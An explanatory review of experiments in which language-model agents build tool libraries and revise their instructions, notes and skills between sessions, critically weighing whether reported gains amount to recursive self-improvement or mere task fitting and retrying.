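# Language-model agents that build tools and revise themselves over many sessions: what the experiments show about recursive self-improvement

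## What these experiments are and what "recursive" means

A self-improving language-model agent is a language model together with software that the model can revise between runs. Researchers give the agent a series of tasks, instruct it to write tools or rewrite its own instructions, and measure whether later runs improve on earlier ones. Although the model itself usually does not change, many researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, a name that goes back to speculation about machines that design better machines. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found 173 preprints with the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract by mid-October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since 1 September.

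### The parts and the cycle

The language model behind a chatbot is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. These experiments leave the weights unchanged, and the trained model with its fixed weights is called the *base model*. Engineers surround it with a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which consists of the model's standing instructions, the tools it may call, its notes, its *skills* (saved procedures it can load when a task calls for them) and the code that controls what happens next. The base model and harness together make an *agent*. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a model that is invoked once is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory.

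A *session* is one bounded run of work. When it ends, the conversation is lost and only saved files remain. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess this way. The player started each game without the transcripts or temporary files of earlier games, and had only the Python tools, written strategies and notes saved in earlier rounds. The *improver* is the model or program that proposes the changes. It can be the same base model given a different instruction, as in the chess experiment, or a different model.

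Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write the agent after step $t$ as

$$A_t = (f, H_t)$$

where $f$ is the base model and $H_t$ the harness. The $f$ has no subscript because it stays the same throughout. One cycle, with an acceptance rule added to their equations, runs like this:

1. The agent $A_{t-1}$ works through a batch of tasks. Each task leaves a final output and a trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what came back.
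2. The experiment's software saves outputs and trajectories as evidence, $D_t$, often with scores or error messages.
3. The improver $e$ takes the old harness and the evidence and proposes a change: $\Delta H_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t)$.
4. An acceptance rule decides whether the change stays. If it does, $H_t$ is the old harness with the change applied; if not, $H_t = H_{t-1}$.
5. The software clears the conversation, and the next session starts with $A_t = (f, H_t)$.

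The batch can be as small as one game. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let the improver revise the harness after every new game, whereas Singh and colleagues' chess players finished sixteen training games before each revision.

For example, suppose an agent has to clean sales spreadsheets, ten per session, and a checking program compares each result with a correct copy. In the first session the agent writes new code for every file and gets six right. According to the record, it wrote much the same code ten times and confused day and month in the four files that failed. The improver proposes saving one script that handles dates properly and adding an instruction for the agent to run it first. The acceptance rule is to process the same ten files again and keep the change if more of them pass. Nine pass, so the script and the instruction are kept.

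The second session starts with ten new files and an empty conversation. The model has no record of having written the script, and runs it because the instructions say to. The script gets eight files right. The other two use a decimal comma, and the improver's first patch turns every comma into a decimal point, which ruins three files where the comma separates thousands. The acceptance rule rejects that patch. A later version, which checks the currency column before changing any comma, passes. The third session starts with the repaired script, and the agent gets nine files right at the first attempt. The model $f$ is the same throughout. The rise from six correct files to eight and then nine could reflect learning, or the third batch could simply have been easier.

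### What people still decide

The spreadsheet agent did not choose its files and could not alter the checking program. In these experiments, people usually set the tasks, the scoring, the acceptance rule, the budget and the instruction to improve, and the agent works within those limits. Xu and colleagues fix the games, their difficulty and their order before a run begins. The improver may edit its own workspace, but it cannot open the benchmark's code or run the tasks itself. Lin and colleagues give every pairing of agent and improver the same starting harness, task stream, prompt templates, revision budget and turn limit per task, so that only the models differ. The agent revises itself only because a prompt tells it to, so this is prompted self-modification.

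Acceptance rules vary in strictness. In the chess experiment, a revision had to be well formed and its code had to run, but it did not have to raise the score, so a harmful revision could be accepted. When Singh and colleagues applied the same protocol to the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until a tool-making error at the final checkpoint made its results drop sharply. *Recuris*, the system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), is stricter and accepts a patch only if it repairs the tasks on which the agent failed without making results worse on a separate set.

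*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "loop closure" for how much of the improvement process, from generating tasks to committing changes, the system does without outside intervention. By that measure, the field is far from closed loops. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the improvement, while humans audit the outcome and control deployment.

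### Four things under one name

Early ideas of recursive self-improvement were more ambitious than today's experiments. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes, that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is the strictest version. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility, the quantity its designers want it to maximise. Working programs did much less. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports that EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to throw out the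 unproductive ones. Today's agents test their changes instead of proving that they help. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes them as editing their own scaffold and keeping whichever variant scores higher.

Researchers and journalists now use "self-improvement" to mean at least four different things. The simplest is retrying a task. When the spreadsheet agent's code crashes, the agent reads the error message, fixes the code and runs it again. This improves only that one answer, because the next session starts from the same harness.

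Keeping a useful change is different, because the saved script alters every later session. Most of the experiments are of this type, and whether they count as "recursive" is disputed. *RRSI* (2026) presents repeated edits to a harness around a frozen model as a form of recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies a stricter test, whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made, and treats systems with fixed rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes as precursors. The notation $\Delta H_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t)$ supports the stricter reading, because the improver $e$ has no subscript. It works on a better harness each round, but its own procedure need not improve.

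Changing the improver would turn $e$ into $e_t$. Suppose the spreadsheet improver rewrote its own instructions so that it tried every patch on files from several companies before proposing it, and its later patches then worked more often. Recursive self-improvement requires both the rewrite and the later gain. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a related distinction from Duan and colleagues. They call recursion structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and effective when it also produces better successors at a comparable budget and under independent assessment. Effective recursion is close to the sense that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, in which self-improvement must expand the capacity to improve as well as performance on tasks.

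Changes to the improver seem to be rare unless the set-up explicitly allows them. Xu and colleagues examined 915 changes that three methods had kept across six games. Of these, 87.9% altered prompts or memory, 12.1% altered the rest of the harness, and none altered the improver, although one of the methods, HyperAgents, was allowed to edit its entire code repository. In a follow-up on one game, some variants explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, and between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes they kept did alter it. The follow-up also started from a different harness, so the explicit permission may not be the whole explanation. The percentages also depend on how a language model sorted the changes into categories.

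The blog essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an even stricter definition, under which the system must also strengthen the test that judges it, without gaining the ability to cheat. According to the essay, no public system yet does this. Such a requirement makes improvement harder to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that when a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, so a rising curve may reflect only the new judge. Demonstrating this kind of recursion would therefore require a separate test that stays fixed.

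Training a successor model changes $f$ itself. The spreadsheet records might become training data for a new model that cleans files correctly without any script. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports a larger version of this, in which Anthropic's Jack Clark writes of systems that could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors". Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that recursive self-improvement requires a system to enhance its own training and its hardware, and to test the result exhaustively in the real world. No experiment with a fixed base model meets that standard. Good's idea did not quite require that much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as a feedback process in technology that AI agents, people, automated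 evaluators and computing infrastructure could carry on together. Even on that reading, each round has to add to the capacity for the next, and a script that cleans spreadsheets does not obviously do so.

### Self-improvement or task fitting

A Gödel machine's proof would cover every situation its axioms describe, but a score covers only the tasks that produced it. In the first spreadsheet session, the acceptance rule tested the script on the same ten files whose failures had shaped it, so passing nine of them is little evidence that it would work on an eleventh. The script might even contain the exact column names of those ten files and fail on any others.

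Xu and colleagues base a definition on this worry. A gain counts as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent never met during revision, and as task fitting to the extent that it is confined to the training instances. If a script works on next month's sales files, that is some evidence of self-improvement. If it also handles much messier files, the evidence is stronger, and help with hospital records would be stronger evidence still.

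The benchmark results include gains that carried over to unseen instances of a game and gains that did not. AHE, a method that revises an agent's prompts, tools and control code, raised its score from 0.768 to 1.009 on instances of the game Farm that it had already played. On unseen instances of the same difficulty, the revised agent scored 1.080, while the original agent scored 1.105. That decline is small and could be noise, but the gain on Farm did not carry over. On the game Combat, HyperAgents went from 0.597 to 1.433 on unseen instances and from 0.233 to 1.314 on harder ones. Of the 18 combinations of method and game, 16 improved on unseen instances at the training difficulty. Although the benchmark rejects duplicate task descriptions, two different descriptions can generate the same underlying game, so some "unseen" instances may repeat games the agent has already played.

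The tasks in the final test must also play no part in any earlier choice. If a researcher uses a set of files to pick the best of twenty harnesses, the chosen harness is fitted to those files even though the improver never saw them. The separate set in the *Recuris* gate has this problem because it helps decide which patches are kept, so a clean measurement needs another set. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that, among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection. The true share may be lower, because a language-model assistant did the first round of coding and made errors more often than the human coder. In a random sample that a human coded independently, the figure was 45%.

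Passing this test shows that the final agent is better than the initial one. "Recursive" adds the claim that the improver is also better, which the test doesn't establish. To check that claim, a researcher has to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and budget, then compare the agents they produce. Of the 26 studies in the census that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison and four reported this one.

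## Building tools and reusing them in later sessions

The date-handling script that the spreadsheet agent saved in its first session is a tool, and an agent that keeps saving such programs builds a tool library. A saved tool helps in later sessions only if the agent finds and runs it, and a rising score does not show whether the agent did so.

### The life of a tool

Before an agent can write a tool, someone or something has to identify the need for one. The Minecraft agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) skipped this step by saving a program for every task it completed. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the tools for an Amazon warehouse were based on a written procedure, with one tool for each of its 44 decision points. An agent that has to notice the need itself while doing other work may continue that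 work without building a tool.

The next difficulty is how general to make the tool. A function that searches a shop's catalogue is useful in many tasks, but very few tasks also need the results marked as on sale. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) found many such narrow functions among the tools made by SkillWeaver, which turns recordings of solved web tasks into code. Agents never called a large portion of SkillWeaver's tools during the evaluation. GPT-4 was prompted in Voyager to write generic, reusable functions, but its code sometimes called game functions that did not exist.

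Testing should catch errors of that kind. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) rejects code that does not parse, sends the model a detailed report when a program crashes, and discards a program if more than half of its output fields come back as "Unknown", "None" or zero. A program can pass such checks and still compute the wrong thing. One of the Amazon tools passed its offline tests even though its data source counted all events so far instead of only those still in progress, as the procedure required. If no ready-made test exists, another language model often has to judge the result. Voyager used a second copy of GPT-4, which sometimes missed a success, for instance by not recognizing spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

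How an agent stores a tool determines whether it can find the tool again. Voyager stored each program with an *embedding* of its description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafted a rough plan, and the software compared the plan with the stored descriptions and put the five closest programs in GPT-4's prompt. This search can miss a good program if its description is vague or if near-duplicates fill the five places. Listing every tool in the prompt avoids the search, but the list takes up more of the model's input as the library grows.

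Even with the right tool in its prompt, the model may write fresh code instead, or call the tool with the wrong inputs. In both SkillCraft and the Amazon system, the agent therefore goes back to doing the step by hand if a saved program fails. Chen and colleagues found that errors spread through deeply nested skills, where saved programs call other saved programs, and that shallow, well-tested libraries were more robust and cheaper to run.

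A tool can also stop working. One of Amazon's data sources switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75, and a monitoring agent caught the change in the tools' logs. Kujanpää and colleagues keep numbered versions of every tool, so engineers can replace or restore one without retraining the agent. SkillCraft doesn't maintain tools this way, and its agents can save, fetch, list and run programs but not delete them.

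### Early libraries and a count of reuse

In Voyager, GPT-4 proposed the agent's next goal, wrote a program for it, ran the program in the game and revised it for up to four rounds. When Wang and colleagues removed only the library of saved programs, the number of newly discovered items levelled off in the later stages. Iron tools took an average of 29 rounds of prompting without the library and 21 with it. Only the full system made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The library made no clear difference for wooden and stone tools.

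In another test, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and faced four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. This is a better test of reuse because the library already existed and the tasks were new. With the library, the agent succeeded in all twelve attempts and needed between 18 and 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without it, the agent succeeded in eleven and needed between 26 and 36. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it.

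These results agree, though each condition had only three runs. Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, and still about 13 times faster without its library, so the library explains little of that headline figure. Other parts of the harness had large effects. Replacing GPT-4's goals with random ones cut the number of discovered items by 93%, and removing the second GPT-4's checks cut it by 73%.

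In *From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents*, Sheng (2024) gave GPT-4 a Windows terminal and a system prompt that encouraged it to write reusable programs for itself. In three case studies, the agent made tools for viewing and editing files, a simple retrieval program, and tools for searching the internet, though a person requested the file editor and listed the functions it should have. Sheng warns that the examples may be "cherry-picked" and does not claim experimental rigour. They show that a prompted model can build working tools and then use them, but there was no comparison run to test whether the tools improve its work.

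None of this work measured how often agents reused what they had saved. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted reuse in two mathematical systems with reported gains in accuracy. Neither accuracy nor measures of code quality can show whether an agent reuses its tools, because a strong model can solve a problem without using its library.

LEGO-Prover, the first of these systems, writes proofs in Isabelle, a language that lets a computer check every step. It saves lemmas, small proven results that might help with later proofs, and had accumulated more than 20,000. In the released logs, which cover the final attempts on solved problems, the model's prompts included 1,233 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Even when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched only for lemma names, they found six that recurred, each once.

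TroVE saves Python functions in a library and makes fifteen attempts at each question: five ignore the library, five write a new helper function and five use a stored one. It then returns the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, its libraries ended up with fifteen learned functions. Correct solutions reused two of these functions, a total of three times. One checked whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square.

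They then measured how the systems scored when reuse was impossible. A version of LEGO-Prover that shared nothing between problems solved only one problem fewer than the original, although this test covered just twelve problems and two runs. For TroVE, they kept the fifteen attempts but removed access to the library, so the model wrote helper functions but could not reuse them. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

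Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the gains to repeated attempts at the same problem. LEGO-Prover retries lemmas that the proof checker has rejected, and TroVE takes a majority vote. If so, the systems improve by retrying a task, the simplest kind of "self-improvement", although they appear to accumulate knowledge. A word-for-word count would miss indirect reuse, in which an old lemma serves as an example for a new one, but if such reuse helped, the versions without sharing should have done worse. The researchers also suspect that the questions are too varied for home-made Python functions to add much to the standard ones. After a second study of LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, called for comparisons that give the baseline an equal computing budget.

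### Two informal trials with coding agents

Two developers tried agent-built tools on ordinary software jobs, which are very different from mathematical test sets. One, at the software company ngrok, used a self-modifying agent called bmo as their main coding agent for two weeks, over nearly 100 sessions. Bmo started with three tools: one to run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), one to load a skill, and one to reload its tools after a change.

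The developer gave bmo four improvement loops. The first was an instruction to interrupt its work and build a tool as soon as something went wrong. The second logged the user's corrections and preferences during a session, and the third had bmo write a short reflection at the end. The fourth was a maintenance review every ten sessions, in which bmo went through its records and built improvements from a list of postponed ideas. After eight reviews, it had eleven new tools and seven skills.

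The loops that ran at a fixed time worked better than those that relied on bmo to notice something. bmo wrote its closing reflection every time, but it used the skill for logging corrections only twice in more than 60 sessions, though the developer later found that the system prompt had described that skill too thinly. bmo was also instructed to build at once, but it put off nearly everything until the next review and built or substantially improved only two tools during other work. A new skill meant to break this habit worked once, when it was created, and then bmo went back to putting work off.

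Some of the tools were clearly useful. In the first week bmo failed to start a web server, test it and shut it down again, and the developer had to stop the process by hand. By the second week a purpose-built tool handled the whole sequence. The post gives the general command tool a success rate of 84%, but its sample log records 622 successes in 676 calls, which is 92%. The four specialised tools range from 80% to 100%, so whether they are more reliable depends on which figure for the general tool is right. They also did different jobs from the general tool. The experiment had no control in which a copy of bmo kept its original three tools and was given the same tasks. The effect of the new tools therefore cannot be separated from the effects of the changing work and of the developer's own diagnoses, which prompted several of the changes to bmo.

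In the other trial, described in the Latent Space post *Can coding agents self-improve?*, Alessio asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to build the tools they thought they would need for freelance programming jobs. GPT-5 built seventeen command-line utilities, including a code search and a checker for the computer's set-up, and Opus 4 built ten larger programs. Each model then had to rebuild a small podcasting application with a different web framework. Both nearly succeeded on the first attempt, with some help on software dependencies. Asked afterwards, both answered that they had used none of the tools they had built, apart from kinds they already knew, and GPT-5 wrote that it hadn't needed any of them.

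Alessio had the models add the tools they now wished for, reset the application and repeated the task. The results were similar, and the models again reported not using their tools. GPT-5 had built a tool for RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between parts of an application, after running into trouble with it. When RabbitMQ caused trouble again, GPT-5 fixed the problem directly instead of using the tool. Alessio had planned to compare runs with and without the tools but reports no run without them. The only evidence that the models didn't use the tools is their own account, which a count of tool calls could have confirmed. The trial also used only one task, which both models could nearly do unaided, so it provides little evidence about harder work, where a tool might have been worth using.

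### A library compared with plain memory

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents reuse skills across 100 linked tasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks run from easy to hard, ordered so that earlier skills can help with later tasks. By one automatic estimate, 69.5% of the tasks that could draw on an earlier skill needed one. After every task, the agent receives feedback and may write a new skill or modify an old one. Most of these skills are written procedures, so the benchmark tests the reuse of saved know-how in general, not just saved programs.

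Agents that worked through the tasks in sequence beat agents that started each task from nothing in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the sequential agents kept their earlier conversation and feedback as well as their skills, and any of these could have produced the gain. Guan and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three domains with the conversation and feedback kept but no ability to write skills. On average, agents scored 0.469 when they started each task from nothing, 0.585 when they kept only the conversation and feedback, and 0.582 when they also had the skill library.

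On average, then, the library made no measurable difference. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with one exact answer rose from 0.321 to 0.857, and the final score was the same with or without skills. The effect of skills differed by type of task, however. On exact answers, the agent did better with skills in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended answers, which a language model graded, it did better without skills in five of six. A saved procedure may keep the agent to a required format, but it may also keep it to a way of answering that does not suit the next question.

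The result has limited bearing on agents that lose their conversation between sessions. Both conditions kept the conversation, so the comparison measured only what the skill library added to it. The benchmark has no condition with the skills but without the conversation, so it doesn't show how much a library can preserve by itself.

Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex, a stronger model, but called them less often. They interpret this as fragmentation, in which the weaker model stores a separate procedure for each experience while the stronger one merges related experiences. Two models are too few to establish a rule. GPT-4o still improved, and on tasks with valid outputs in both conditions, it gained more from working in sequence than Opus 4.7 did. This fits the finding that remembered conversation and feedback supply much of the benefit.

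### Fewer tokens and fewer errors

A library of saved programs can reduce the number of tokens a model uses even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Tokens are the short pieces of words that language models read and write, and using more of them takes more time and money. Chen and colleagues designed SkillCraft to measure this saving. Its 126 tasks repeat the same operations on three to five items, such as fetching and analysing the history of several code repositories. With only basic tools, the model has to read each result and copy it into the next call. A saved program passes the result along inside the code, so the model doesn't have to read it.

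Reusing saved programs cut token use by up to 80%. GPT-5.2 used an average of 1.23 million tokens per task without saved programs and 0.26 million with them, a cut of 79%. It also solved 114 tasks with them, compared with 109 without. The token saving is much more convincing than the five extra tasks, but it is close to a best case, since the tasks repeat by design and the average covers only tasks that the model solved in both conditions. Models with higher initial success rates tended to save more tokens.

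Kujanpää and colleagues' agent diagnoses alarms on the loading dock of an Amazon warehouse by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. It used to write new code at each point to query data. Now a separate model writes tools for the agent in advance, tests them on cases with known answers and repairs them for up to three rounds. People review a new version before it goes into service. In production, with the model Qwen3 32B, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%.

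The tools also reduced errors. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate of a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, fell from 1.7% to 0.8% (a 53% reduction), and that of Qwen3 32B fell from 2.8% to 1.8% (36%). The two headline figures, 42% and 53%, therefore come from different models. Without tools, the agent had sometimes queried a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and reported it wrongly. A fixed program removes that variation between runs. This is a strong case for saved tools in repetitive work, but the tools were built offline by a stronger model, GLM-4.7, and not by the agent on the dock.

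### When the maker is also the user

Lou and colleagues ran five models as web agents, with and without tools, on websites built to resemble real ones. Tools written by people raised every model's success rate, by between 12.4 and 19.6 percentage points on the main benchmark, WebArena. Tools written by language models gave consistent gains only to models clearly weaker than the tools' maker. With tools made by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, whereas GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, rose from 24.4% to 28.6%.

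They then varied the tool maker on two websites. It used SkillWeaver's method on an online shop's administration site and WALT, which produces fewer and simpler tools, on a Reddit-style forum. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Maker of the tools | Shop: GPT-5 | Shop: GPT-5-mini | Shop: GPT-5-nano | Forum: GPT-5 | Forum: GPT-5-mini | Forum: GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 43.4 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
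| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 29.7 | 16.5 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5-nano improved whichever model made its tools. With its own tools, GPT-5 gained about one percentage point on each site, or one or two tasks. GPT-5-mini's own tools raised its score on the shop site and lowered it on the forum. Lou and colleagues chose these two sites because the effects of tools were most distinct there, so the size of the effects may not be typical. They describe tool-making as transferring ability from a stronger model to a weaker one.

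When an agent builds tools for itself, the same base model writes and uses them, and in that situation the gains were small or inconsistent. A tool that GPT-5 writes for GPT-5-nano gives the weaker model a solution it might not have worked out, but a tool that GPT-5 writes for itself is mostly code it could have written on the spot. Alessio drew much the same conclusion from Opus 4's explanation of why it had ignored its tools. The tools that people wrote for the web agents, by contrast, connected directly to the websites' own software and so could replace long sequences of clicks. GPT-5 gained 13.4 points from those, so strong models can evidently benefit from tools that offer them something new.

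SkillCraft's results are consistent with this. Its stronger models benefited more, but mainly by using fewer tokens, and a model can save many tokens by reusing code that it already knows how to write. These savings help recursive self-improvement only indirectly. The next round of tool-building takes fewer tokens, but the base model is no more capable than before, so the agent would have to use the saved tokens to find better tools.

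A self-built tool could also contain information that the model lacked at the start. Given only the written procedure, GLM-4.7 produced a tool that passed every held-out test case 75.7% of the time. When Kujanpää and colleagues also gave it records of real queries and let it repair its failures against known answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. The base model was the same, and the improvement came from information about the warehouse's data. An agent that tested its tools this thoroughly could pass on what it had learned about its environment to later sessions, even though its weights had not changed. Most of the known answers came from a labelling program that followed experts' instructions, but a variant that did without these answers came within three percentage points.

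## Revising instructions, notes and skills between sessions

An agent can also save what it has learned about its environment as text in its standing instructions, its notes, or a written skill. Text is quicker to write than a program and can cover things that no program would, such as a customer's dislike of abbreviations. But nobody can test it by running it, and it has no effect unless the base model reads it and acts on it.

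### How a record of work becomes advice

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an early method for learning from failed attempts. The environment returns only a pass or fail, or a number. The model then writes a short summary of what went wrong, and the software adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. After twelve rounds, agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps only the three most recent reflections. Lin and colleagues class Reflexion with early systems that learn from one attempt at a task to the next, which is closer to retrying than to keeping a lasting change.

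Notes that serve many different tasks keep growing and are harder to update. One approach, called Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite all its notes after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this approach that they call context collapse. Their example comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

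Their own method, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the notes. It stores them as a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. One round of ACE runs like this:

1. The *Generator*, which is the agent itself, attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt.
2. The *Reflector* reads the trajectory and the test results, and sometimes a correct solution. It writes down the error, its root cause, the right approach and a lesson, and labels playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral.
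3. The *Curator* compares the lesson with the current playbook and proposes only what is missing.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds the new entries and updates the counters. It also compares the entries' embeddings from time to time and removes near-duplicates.

The prompts for these roles include a worked example in which an agent has to add up the money its user has sent to roommates this year. The agent searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and arrives at 79 instead of 1,068. The Reflector notes that the phone's contact list records who the roommates are, and the Curator adds a rule to identify people from the contact list, never from payment descriptions. The next session starts with that rule and an instruction to read the playbook first and use whatever is relevant, but it doesn't include the failed attempt. On AppWorld, adding the playbook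 more than doubled the tokens the agent read per task, although a provider can store the unchanging part and charge less for it.

Most of ACE's gain on AppWorld came from adding entries to its playbook one by one. On the standard test tasks, the average of two success measures was 53.3 without a playbook and 70.3 with one. The average was only 56.9 when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the whole playbook instead of adding to it.

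ACE does not test an entry before keeping it, so a wrong lesson can stay in the playbook. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals. On FiNER, a task in which a model labels figures in financial documents with one of 139 types, accuracy was 70.7% without a playbook and 78.3% with a normal one. Harmful advice at every fifth step reduced it to 76.1%, and at every step to 66.7%. The method therefore tolerates occasional mistakes, but it needs some reliable signal of what went wrong. On AppWorld, failed code provides that signal even without correct solutions. An agent working on FiNER without the right answers has no such signal, and one that updated its playbook as it worked scored 67.3%.

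### Whether stored experience helps later sessions

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures what saved text contributes to the later work of personal agents, which keep a user's preferences, files and routines from one day to the next. Its 204 episodes form 26 families. Each episode is a separate session, so only saved files carry over. For example, the user might state a rule in one episode and need the agent to apply it in a later one without being reminded. Each later episode ran twice with the same prompt, tools and grader, once with access to the files saved in earlier episodes and once without. The gain is the difference between the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

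All seven models gained when they ran in Hermes, an existing harness for personal agents. The average gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, but they varied by type of task:

| What the later episode required | Gain, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Using a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Repeating a procedure with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 |
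| Looking up information that the researchers had stored in advance | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The gains on facts are partly built into the test, because an agent cannot guess a preference that nobody has told it. One advantage of using an invented user's preferences is that no model can have learned them in training, whereas *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may improve on familiar tasks by using what it already knows. Procedures are more informative about self-improvement, because a capable model could often work one out unaided, and saved procedures added little. Xue and colleagues describe what they measure as a foundation for recursive self-improvement, not the full thing.

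They also checked the logs to see whether agents had saved, retrieved and used the right material. In the less successful runs, agents drafted a plan before looking at their notes, or left a working procedure in the transcript instead of saving it as a skill. Some kept using a fact that the user had corrected in an earlier session. Results also depended on the harness. In one called Agent-Zero, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.08 lower with its saved material than without it.

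Xue and colleagues then designed five fixes themselves and combined them in a system called Hermes+. With MiniMax-M2.7, the average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on corrected facts doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, but on procedures a gain of 0.05 became a loss of 0.02.

The gain from memory can also grow while the agent's scores get worse. One fix forced the agent to consult its memory before answering any question that depended on the past. Used alone, it produced the largest average gain, 0.17, but the agent's score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain grew only because the score without memory fell even further.

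### Skills written by people and by agents

Human-written skills give an idea of how much a good procedure can add. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with an automatic check. It pairs each task with skills people wrote for that kind of work, excluding any that gave away the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training already covers those last two fields well.

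Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills for each task and then solve the task using only those skills. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with working without skills.

| Model and harness | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |

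Some of the self-written skills contained confident but wrong advice. In other runs the agent never opened the skills while solving the task, or it spent effort writing them that it would otherwise have put into the task. Only the first problem concerns the advice itself, so the losses overstate how bad the advice was. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier release of the benchmark, in which the average loss was only 1.3 points over seven combinations. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the tasks and their instructions have changed between versions, so the larger loss in the later release doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

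More importantly for self-improvement, these agents wrote their skills before trying the task, so they had no trajectories or error messages to learn from and could write down only what they already knew. The experiment is good evidence that asking a model to write down its expertise doesn't add to that expertise, but it doesn't test whether agents can improve their skills by revising them after attempting the task.

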